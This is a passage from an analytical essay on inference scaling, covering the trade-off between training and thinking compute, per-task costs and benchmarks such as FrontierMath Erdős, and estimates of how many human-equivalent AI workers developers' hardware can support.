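This expression does not include the number of attempts, so with *p* and *f* both at 1%, half of the accepted answers are wrong however much computation the owner uses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this problem on two sets of programming exercises with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts could match the accuracy that a sufficiently strong model reached in one. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below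 ten.

Mathematics has a similar problem even when the final answer is known, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic marking and marking by hand that remained however many attempts the models made, and was larger on harder problems. The faulty reasoning would matter to a user who wants to build on the argument, though perhaps not to one who wants only the answer.

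### How much training is it worth?

Developers can also improve a model by training it more, so researchers have tried to work out how much extra training computation can replace extra computation on each task, and vice versa. The cleanest experiment used Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex agents using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning through self-play, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. Jones could vary both how long an agent trained and how many positions it examined before each move.

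On the 9 × 9 board, an agent with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Ten times as much search was therefore worth about seven times as much training, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. Jones had expected gaining strength through extra search to take much less compute than through extra training. He suggested that search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the agent's play in all of them.

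Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex experiments and examined four other techniques, including repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. Even within Hex, the amount of search needed to replace training depended on the agent's skill. Weak agents needed 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to make up for one order of magnitude less training, strong agents needed less than one, and agents near perfect play could no longer trade one for the other. For language models, they expected inference to replace the most training where software can check answers with little compute and failed attempts do no harm. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, and did not expect many economically important tasks to meet both conditions.

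*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, later compared models on graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude. The models trained with less compute may also be smaller, in which case each token would take less computation and the difference in inference FLOP would be smaller still.

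| Source | Kind of task | Extra inference | Training it replaces | Orders of training per order of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex on a 9 × 9 board | 15 times | 10 times | 0.85 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 0.7 to 1 |
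| Villalobos and Atkinson | Cheaply checked programs and proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| MIRI | Science questions | 14 times, in tokens | 10 times | 0.86 |

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, condensed the estimates of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson into a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), one of his essays for that research organisation:

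$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. According to the rule, a model that uses 100 times as much inference on a task performs like one with about 25 times as much pre-training. The figure of 0.7 lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from the earlier work, so it isn't an additional measurement. Ord (2025) restates this range in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an updated version of the essay. Ten times the inference can have the same effect as 3 to 10 times the pre-training, though performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude.

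The rule says how much each kind of computation improves performance, not which is cheaper. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every task, so the better choice depends on how much people will use the model. Snell and colleagues compared a Google model that was allowed to revise or search with one about 14 times larger that answered once. They gave both the same total computation for training and use. Suppose that each model trains on *X* tokens, and that the larger one then writes *Y* tokens over its lifetime. By the formulas for training and generation given earlier, the smaller model can write

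$$14 + \frac{39X}{Y}$$

times as many tokens for the same total. If the models will write only a tenth as many tokens as they trained on, the smaller one gets about 400 tokens for each of the larger one's. If they will write ten times as many as they trained on, it gets only about 18. Snell and colleagues found that extra thinking was often the better investment for a lightly used model. For a heavily used one this remained true only of the easier questions, and on harder ones the larger model did better.

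Heavy use is the case that matters for the many-copies argument. If the larger model runs for as long as it trained, on the same hardware, then *Y* is about 3*X* and the smaller one gets 27 times as many tokens. The comparison also favours the smaller model in two ways. The larger one was not given extra thinking time. The researchers also sampled 2,048 answers per question to judge how hard it was, and so which method suited it, and did not count that computation.

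### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, included two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The score rose with more reinforcement learning and when the model thought for longer about each question. The points lay close to a straight line in both graphs, which many people took as a sign of steady progress.

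The cost axes in both graphs were logarithmic, so equal distances along them stood for equal multiples of computation. Ord explained what this means in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on such a chart has the form

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10}(\text{cost})$$

Each equal gain in score therefore multiplies the cost by the same amount. 

Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that 100 times as much inference typically raises a score from about 20% to about 80%. If a score of 20% costs $1 per question, a score of 50% costs $10 and a score of 80% costs $100. Going from 20% to 30% adds about $1.15 per question, and going from 70% to 80% adds about $54.

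In the same essay, Ord found that the line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep as the line for thinking time. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training. The training still helped by teaching the models to make use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison of an ordinary model with its reasoning successor, Ord attributes most of the improvement to chains of thought about 30 times as long.

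A straight line is also weak evidence of how well a model reasons. In his Forethought essay, Ord points out that the curves in *Large Language Monkeys* have much the same shape, even though they come from trying each problem many times from scratch. He guesses that o1 did better than this brute-force method, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts.

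In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at a lower compute setting and 88% at a higher one on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find simple but earlier language models did very poorly on. The o1 models had scored up to 32%. The higher o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1's cheapest setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do one for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, and nobody had run the two models at the same cost, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more thinking. Ord (2025) reported that the cost estimate for the lower o3 setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle.

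Logarithmic returns are common in AI, including in training. Jones's Hex agents gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in training computation. How much logarithmic returns matter depends on how valuable the last small gains in performance are. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that such returns probably limit widespread use, but suggests that the situation would be different if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist.

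### Where the gains stop

Scores can't rise in a straight line on a logarithmic chart forever, since they can't exceed 100%, and many level off earlier. In Hex, each agent's strength followed an S-curve as its search grew. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that inference can replace training over a range of a few orders of magnitude in most cases. Combining techniques extends this range less than one might hope, because two techniques often correct the same mistakes. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reduce training compute by at most two or three orders of magnitude.

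Developers have raised the limit. Ord noted that o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's early reasoning models. That figure compares different models, so it doesn't show that one model could keep improving over the whole range.

Longer thinking helps most when the model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in working out what follows from it, because thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, but even there they saw very little benefit on the hardest questions. In his Forethought essay on governance, Ord suggests looking for tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take them a long time, and says the gains are greatest where someone can check the answer objectively. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* disputes other parts of his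 analysis but agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can solve at all.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. The many-copies argument depends on copies that can carry out long projects, so studies of agents, models that use tools over many steps, are more relevant. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving over the whole range, but eventually no faster than the logarithm of the budget.

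The study measured this with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because if one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other and each enters its best, the side with more attempts wins ten times out of eleven. At first, the agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase by continuing the same session, since they could build on earlier work. Beyond a point that varied with the system and the task, they gained more by starting a new session.

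*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports less favourable results from testing ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks. Performance levelled off as runs got longer, and parallel runs helped less than they could have because the agents often failed to pick out their own successful attempts. The two studies' results may differ partly because of what they measured. A rating can keep rising through improvements too small to turn a failed task into a passed one.

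In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found on two benchmarks of long tasks that a model's gains from more time also depended on its existing abilities. They used this pattern to decide when to stop a run, which cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by only 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. Much of the time in full runs had therefore added little to the scores.

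### Open problems at $300 each

Open problems in mathematics can test whether an AI with a large enough budget can solve what nobody has solved before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures, nearly all from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Wrong answers therefore had almost no chance of passing, so this is close to the ideal case for repeated attempts.

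Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none with the same nominal budget. At this level of difficulty, $300 per conjecture was not enough for a slightly weaker model to solve any.

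Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is two and a half times as many solutions as in the official run, at about 11 times its cost of roughly $20,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget, because not everything else stayed the same.

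The budget, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts per problem all varied in the extra attempts, so nobody can tell whether a new solution came from a longer attempt or from another try. Two of the five conjectures were each solved in only one of three attempts, and the cost of solving conjecture 74 ranged from $47 to $271. With so few successes, luck could easily change the total.

Even in the official run, spending per attempt was uneven. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch measured spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572, which would bring the run to about $37,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it exceeded the limit. Astra also received a wrong figure for its remaining budget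 and may have paced its work differently as a result.

Part of the money also went to translating arguments into Lean, which can take far more effort than finding them. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before submitting it.

Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. A conjecture that it could solve one time in five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time, so Astra may be able to solve a few of these. If it could solve many of them at that rate, some of the 172 attempts would very probably have succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more does find more solutions, and call for a systematic test that varies the budget and the number of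 attempts separately.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch doesn't list the solutions' costs, so the total doesn't show whether the additional ones came from a stronger model or a larger budget.

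## How does longer thinking change the number of copies?

If each task takes *k* times as many tokens, the same hardware can do only 1/*k* as many tasks in the same time. The Llama-sized example earlier had hardware that generated 5.8 million tokens a second. That was enough for 690,000 copies, if a day of skilled work takes 240,000 tokens. A model that must write ten times as much to do the work well needs 2.4 million tokens per working day, so the hardware replaces 69,000 workers. If it must write a hundred times as much, the hardware replaces 6,900. In general,

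$$\text{human-equivalents} = \frac{R}{8.3\,k}$$

where *R* is the hardware's output in tokens per second, 8.3 is the human rate, and *k* is how many tokens the model needs for each token of human thought.

Ord gives the example of a model that uses 100 times as much inference compute per task. The chips that trained the model can then run it on only 1% as many tasks, which would turn Amodei's "millions" of instances into tens of thousands. Ord considers the number of copies key for policy because it determines how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready.

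Longer thinking reduces the number of copies less if the model thinks hard only about hard problems. An owner can use 1,000 times the usual computation on a deep mathematical question and nothing extra on an easy one. Pre-training a larger model doesn't allow this, because the larger model uses more computation on every task. If 1% of tasks get 1,000 times the usual computation, the average task takes about 11 times as much as before, so the same hardware does about one-eleventh as many tasks, and the hard 1% use 91% of the computation.

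Very long chains of thought can also require more hardware than the formula implies, because they fill up memory. With contexts five times as long, Dean's 2027 chips could hold only a fifth as many copies, each running at the same speed. If those copies also write five times as many tokens per task, the hardware finishes one twenty-fifth as many tasks a day. Models can avoid some of this loss by keeping only a summary of their earlier work.

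### Slower copies or fewer tasks at once

A copy that writes 50 tokens a second finishes a 10,000-token task in a little over three minutes. If the task takes a single chain of a million tokens, the copy needs about five and a half hours. Apart from the memory problem, the hardware can run about as many copies as before, but each takes a hundred times as long to finish.

The owner could instead spend the million tokens on 100 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. These can run at the same time and finish in three minutes, plus the time it takes to choose the best one. Each task occupies 100 copies, so the hardware can work on only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Many systems combine the two methods. With chains ten times as long and ten attempts at each task, every task takes ten times as long and the hardware handles a tenth as many at once.

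In all three cases the hardware does a hundredth as much work per day. Ord says in a footnote that it might be better to think of the systems as a hundred times slower rather than a hundred times fewer. Amodei expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If it were 100 times slower, it would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The copies would then no longer be faster than humans, but there would still be a large number of them.

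Whether losing speed or losing copies matters more depends on the task. A slow copy is no use for a task with a deadline, such as responding to defenders who have noticed an intrusion. Generating text faster would help, but it lowers the hardware's total output. Running several attempts in parallel keeps the speed, but it helps only where something can pick out the right answer. A problem in which each step depends on the one before needs a long chain of reasoning.

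Customers already make a version of this choice when they pick one of the several reasoning levels OpenAI offers for its models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says that higher levels give better results but use more tokens and take longer.

### Compared with a larger model

Ord's figure of 1% compares the thinking model with an equally powerful one that got its ability from pre-training. But the second model would be larger, and each of its tokens would cost more.

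The ratio changes once we count the extra compute a larger pre-trained model needs per token, though Ord does not do this calculation. Under his 0.7 rule, 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training. If the developer follows the Chinchilla recipe, parameters grow as the square root of training compute, so the pre-trained rival is five times as large and needs five times as much compute per token. The thinking model needs 100 times as many tokens, so on equal hardware the rival runs 20 times as many copies rather than 100 times as many.

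Equal hardware isn't quite the right comparison for the many-copies argument, though, because the argument counts the copies that a model's own training cluster could run. If both training runs take the same time, the rival's cluster is 25 times as large, and it runs 500 times as many copies. The same arithmetic for other amounts of thinking gives:

| Extra inference per task | Pre-training it replaces | Rival's cost per token | Rival's copies, same hardware | Rival's copies, own training cluster |
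|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.2 times | 4.5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 100 times | 25 times | 5 times | 20 times as many | 500 times as many |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 11 times | 89 times as many | 11,000 times as many |

These ratios depend on how much pre-training compute extra inference compute can replace. If a tenfold increase in inference matches half an order of magnitude more pre-training, the rival in the middle row runs 32 times as many copies on equal hardware and about 320 times as many on its own cluster. If it matches a full order of magnitude, the rival runs 10 times as many on equal hardware and 1,000 times as many on its own cluster. The bottom row is the least reliable, since many techniques stop helping before inference has increased a thousandfold.

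The larger model may also not exist. It needs 25 times as much training compute and about five times as much training data, and Ord wrote his essay partly in response to reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. If nobody can build the larger model yet, developers can have either a few expert copies of the thinking model or none at all. Those copies are few compared with what Karnofsky predicted for a system that became human-level through training alone, but they arrive earlier than that system would.

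### More expensive than a person

The first copies can fund more chips only if their work is worth more than it costs to run them, and longer thinking makes that less likely. Using ten times as much inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, and Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Few companies would then have a reason to run many copies. Safety researchers could study these systems, and governments could watch them work, before the systems had transformed society.

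Ord later looked for evidence of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR's "time horizon" for a model is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate what each model cost per hour of human work. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best, however long the task was.

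At their cheapest, the models on the chart cost between $0.40 an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. The price rose steeply near the longest tasks each model could manage. Grok 4's price rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human price.

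Those prices are for attempts that fail half the time. If the owner can recognise a failure and try again, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, a measure that METR (2026) includes in a survey of ways to score agents. For o3, this comes to $700 for an hour's worth of successful work. But METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $140 for the same work, close to the human price. The chart is therefore much better evidence that costs rise as a model approaches its limit than that they exceed human wages at that limit.

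On ordinary jobs, agents can be far cheaper than people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two on tasks from a range of occupations. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent built on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. The cost averages cover all the tasks, including those where the work wasn't good enough to use.

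These results fit together if agents are cheap for small jobs and expensive for large ones. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% improvement. It then had agents try to improve the contest's March 2026 record. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal improvements, was between zero and about $3,000.

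GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would speed up training by about 4%. The agents made the early gains cheaply but then stopped improving, so no amount of extra spending made them match a person with a large budget.

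Experiments, rather than thinking, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs in this test, because the agents had constant access to about 32 expensive chips and used them freely. METR expects that a more economical set-up would cut costs substantially without changing the expenditure horizon much or letting the agents get further. The Decoder points out that METR did not test the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better.

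### Twenty thousand workers or twenty million

A rough calculation from around the time of o3's announcement turns the cost of an expert-level AI into a number of workers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year for three years, the company would have about $15 million of compute an hour. A top human expert costs perhaps $300 an hour, and the calculation assumes that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much. Since the AI can work day and night, it puts in about four hours for each hour of a human working week. This gives

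$$\frac{\$15\text{ million}}{\$300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000$$

human-equivalents, against the several hundred million that Karnofsky expected.

The estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents depends mostly on the assumption that the AI costs ten times as much as a human expert. If it cost the same, the same budget would support 200,000. At a hundredth of the human cost, it would support 20 million. The estimate also assumes that all of the developer's compute goes to these workers. If they got only the 6% that Dean expects for AI researchers, the number would fall to 1,200. It also does not account for the possibility that demand for AI drives up the price of chips.

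The calculation illustrates a broader claim that the world may first get fewer, smarter AIs instead of the huge number of human-level ones that the older argument predicted. This is only partly reassuring. If expert-level work later takes little enough computation to run millions of copies, the owner could give a few of them far more computation per task and might get work that no human could do. By the time there are enough human-level copies to worry Karnofsky, there may also be a small number of much more capable ones.

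The first expert-level AIs may also be a poor use of the hardware. For the price of running 20,000 experts at ten times human cost, an owner could run 20 million weaker AIs at a hundredth of human cost. The weaker AIs would be better value for work that divides into many simple pieces, such as searching old software for known kinds of error. But they might be useless for a problem that none of them can solve. In the official run on the Erdős conjectures, four of the five models solved none of the conjectures.

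The number of human-equivalents also depends on the task. An AI that slightly outperforms experts at planning research might write software a hundred times faster than them, so 20,000 copies would replace 20,000 planners or perhaps two million programmers. If the AI is at least as good as the experts at everything, 20,000 is the minimum number of human-equivalents.

### What o3's price implied

When o3 appeared, it cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle at the higher setting, which gave some AI-safety researchers a reason to worry less about Karnofsky's scenario. If the first human-level system were as expensive to use, its owner could not run a huge number of copies. At that price, $15 million of compute an hour would pay for only 5,000 puzzles an hour. The danger from many fast copies would be lower, at least at first, so the danger from a few exceptionally intelligent systems would matter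 relatively more.

High running costs would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. The thief avoids the cost of training but still needs chips for all the thinking. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make stolen and openly published models somewhat less valuable for large-scale use. Someone who needs only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon, might still be able to pay for a lot of thinking about each one.

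The cost of solving a puzzle is weak evidence of what an AI worker would cost, though. A person could solve one for about $3, so o3 was unusually inefficient at this task. Prices for the same benchmark have since fallen a long way. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one system that costs $0.25 per puzzle and a more accurate one that costs $0.62. But for as long as longer thinking remains expensive, its price limits how many copies can run.

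A more basic reply is that running a huge number of copies in parallel is itself a way of scaling inference. A hundred thousand copies working on one plan use as much computation as one system that explores a hundred thousand lines of thought, and if the copies share what they find, the two are hard to distinguish. On this view, inference scaling doesn't reduce Karnofsky's population. The owner decides how to divide a fixed amount of computation among problems.

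The reply is right about the computation, but it doesn't justify the original number of copies, because Karnofsky counted copies that could each do a skilled person's work alone.

### A curve instead of a single number

With a model that answers at once, an owner can ask how many copies the hardware will run and get one answer. Once the same model can do better work by thinking for longer, the answer depends on how good the work has to be. METR proposes describing an agent by a function *s*(*x*), the score it reaches when it spends an amount *x* on a task. Turned around, this gives *x*(*s*), the spending needed to reach a score of *s*. An owner with a total budget *B* can then afford

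$$n(s) = \frac{B}{x(s)}$$

tasks at that standard. The curve slopes downward, because better work costs more. If scores rise with the logarithm of spending, each equal step up in quality divides the number of tasks by the same factor.

Benchmarks that report costs give a few points on such curves. The table below includes two coding and research benchmarks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), and shows how many tasks $1 million would buy at each price.

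| Benchmark | Model | Score | Cost per task | Tasks for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE Atlas* | Gemini 3 Flash | About 15% | $0.35 | 2.9 million |
| *SWE Atlas* | GPT-5.3 Codex | About 35% | $1.15 | 870,000 |
| *SWE Atlas* | GPT-5.4 | About 40% | $1.90 | 530,000 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 | 61,000 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 | 11,000 |

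In the second benchmark, which uses long tasks in AI research and development, the final 0.018 gain in score comes from choosing Opus 4.7 over GPT-5.5, which cuts the number of tasks the same budget covers by more than four-fifths. In *SWE Atlas*, the cheapest model would pass about 430,000 tasks for $1 million, and the best about 210,000. An owner with plenty of easy tasks and a way to spot failures would get more done with the cheap model, but would have to pay for a better one to do any task that the cheap model always fails.

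These points come from different models, so they mix the effects of longer thinking with those of size, training and pricing, but they show the range of choices open to a buyer. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that the cost of a simple office task varied by two orders of magnitude between models. Token price alone is a poor guide to where a model falls on the curve. SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task is what matters, since a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them.

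The curve runs from as many copies as possible with no extra thinking to the whole cluster working on a single problem. In the Llama-sized example, that problem would get 690,000 times the usual inference, which the 0.7 rule would equate with more than 10,000 times the pre-training. No known technique keeps improving a language model's answers at that rate over such a range. Long before that point, the curve reaches a standard that the model can't meet with any amount of inference, so the owner can't run any copies at that standard.

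METR cites evidence that recent models have improved mainly by doing tasks their predecessors could hardly do at any cost, and less by doing the old tasks more cheaply. The first model capable of human-level work in some field might only just manage it, and need so much thinking that only a few copies could do the work. Or a large training run might take the model well past that level, and then a great many copies could do the work from the first day, as Karnofsky assumed.

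The first case is more likely if developers keep getting most of their progress from inference. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using much more compute each time a model runs. Even in that case, AI would reach human level at different kinds of work at different times. Developers could run millions of copies able to write routine software but only a few thousand able to plan a research programme.

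## How many AI workers can today's hardware support?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much work as one person on tasks that AI could already do. This estimate is based on the chips a company had for running its models and the text they generated, rather than on training compute like the earlier copy counts. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a model needs to do a day of human work.

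### From tokens to workers

Epoch estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways, from OpenAI's chips and from its customers' usage. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. About 44% of them, or 480,000, ran finished models, and the rest did training and experiments. Epoch assumed that the chips running models did useful arithmetic at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The chips could therefore generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

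On the usage side, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion. It thought this plausible because Google had reported 980 trillion tokens a month, but Google's figure counts tokens processed, which may include text its models only read.

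At human thinking speed, an eight-hour day takes 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 80 million AI workers. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also made an estimate from METR's timed software tasks. On these, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which is 3 to 33 times the number of tokens in an hour of human thought. An eight-hour day of this work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 2.4 to 24 million workers.

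Epoch kept both conversions because the ratio depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through. The median of 7 million combines the two conversions.

A "worker" here means eight hours of work per day, whereas the earlier figures counted copies running at the same time. Chips can run 24 hours a day, so one continuously running copy counts as three workers, and 7 million workers correspond to about 2.3 million copies.

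### Why the brain gives a lower count

Older estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about Cotra's central estimate, running one for a day takes 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support about 116,000 workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. Epoch describes that as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

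Part of the gap arises because the brain calculation has every worker running around the clock. With eight-hour days, it gives 350,000 workers, just below the bottom of Epoch's interval. The rest arises because GPT-5 uses less computation than is estimated for the brain. At human thinking speed, it uses between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP/s. Even if it needs 8 million tokens for a day's work, it uses at most about 170 trillion FLOP/s, a sixth of the figure for the brain.

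Epoch warns that nobody knows precisely how many FLOP/s a brain performs. The estimate also doesn't establish how much computation a program needs to do a person's job. However, GPT-5 can't do everything a brain does. If a full substitute for a human worker needed about as much compute as a brain, OpenAI's 2025 hardware could have run only a few hundred thousand copies.

### "On the tasks that AIs are able to perform today"

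Epoch's estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that AI systems can already do. METR's token counts measure how many tokens GPT-5 needed for work it could complete. It could not complete some tasks with any number of tokens, so the average excludes them.

Suppose AI can do 30 hours of an engineer's 40-hour week. Seven million digital workers could then take over those 30 hours from about 9 million engineers, but all 9 million would still be needed for the remaining ten hours.

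The conversion also assumes that a day of work costs eight times as much as an hour-long task. According to Understanding AI, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person around three hours, so a full-day project was usually too long for it. Longer tasks also cost more per hour. Ord's figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks is $120 an hour, which buys 12 million tokens an hour at Epoch's price of $10 per million output tokens. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would support only about 200,000 workers, or several times as many if Ord is right that the true costs were lower.

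Models can now do longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A count for 2026 therefore covers many more kinds of work than Epoch's did, though the added tasks probably take more compute.

### More chips, and more tokens per task

Developers also have much more hardware than the amount in Epoch's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five companies at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation worldwide at about 16 million, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. The shares below are based on that total.

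| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

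Together the five companies had 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the total. This assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, only about 12 million chips were in operation, and the five companies had about half of them. Much of the rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and models for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026. They can do this partly by taking over chips that others were using. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At the ratio of workers to chips in Epoch's 2025 estimate, Colossus 1 alone would support more than 4 million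 AI workers.

This kind of growth has a limit. If the two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

The next table updates Epoch's calculation for OpenAI as an illustration and is not a published estimate. This update assumes that half of the company's chips run models, roughly the same share as in 2025, and that each chip generates as many tokens as before.

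| Date | Chips running models | Tokens a day | Workers, by thinking speed | Workers, by METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch) | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 80 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| End of 2025 | 870,000 | 34 trillion | 140 million | 4.3 to 43 million |
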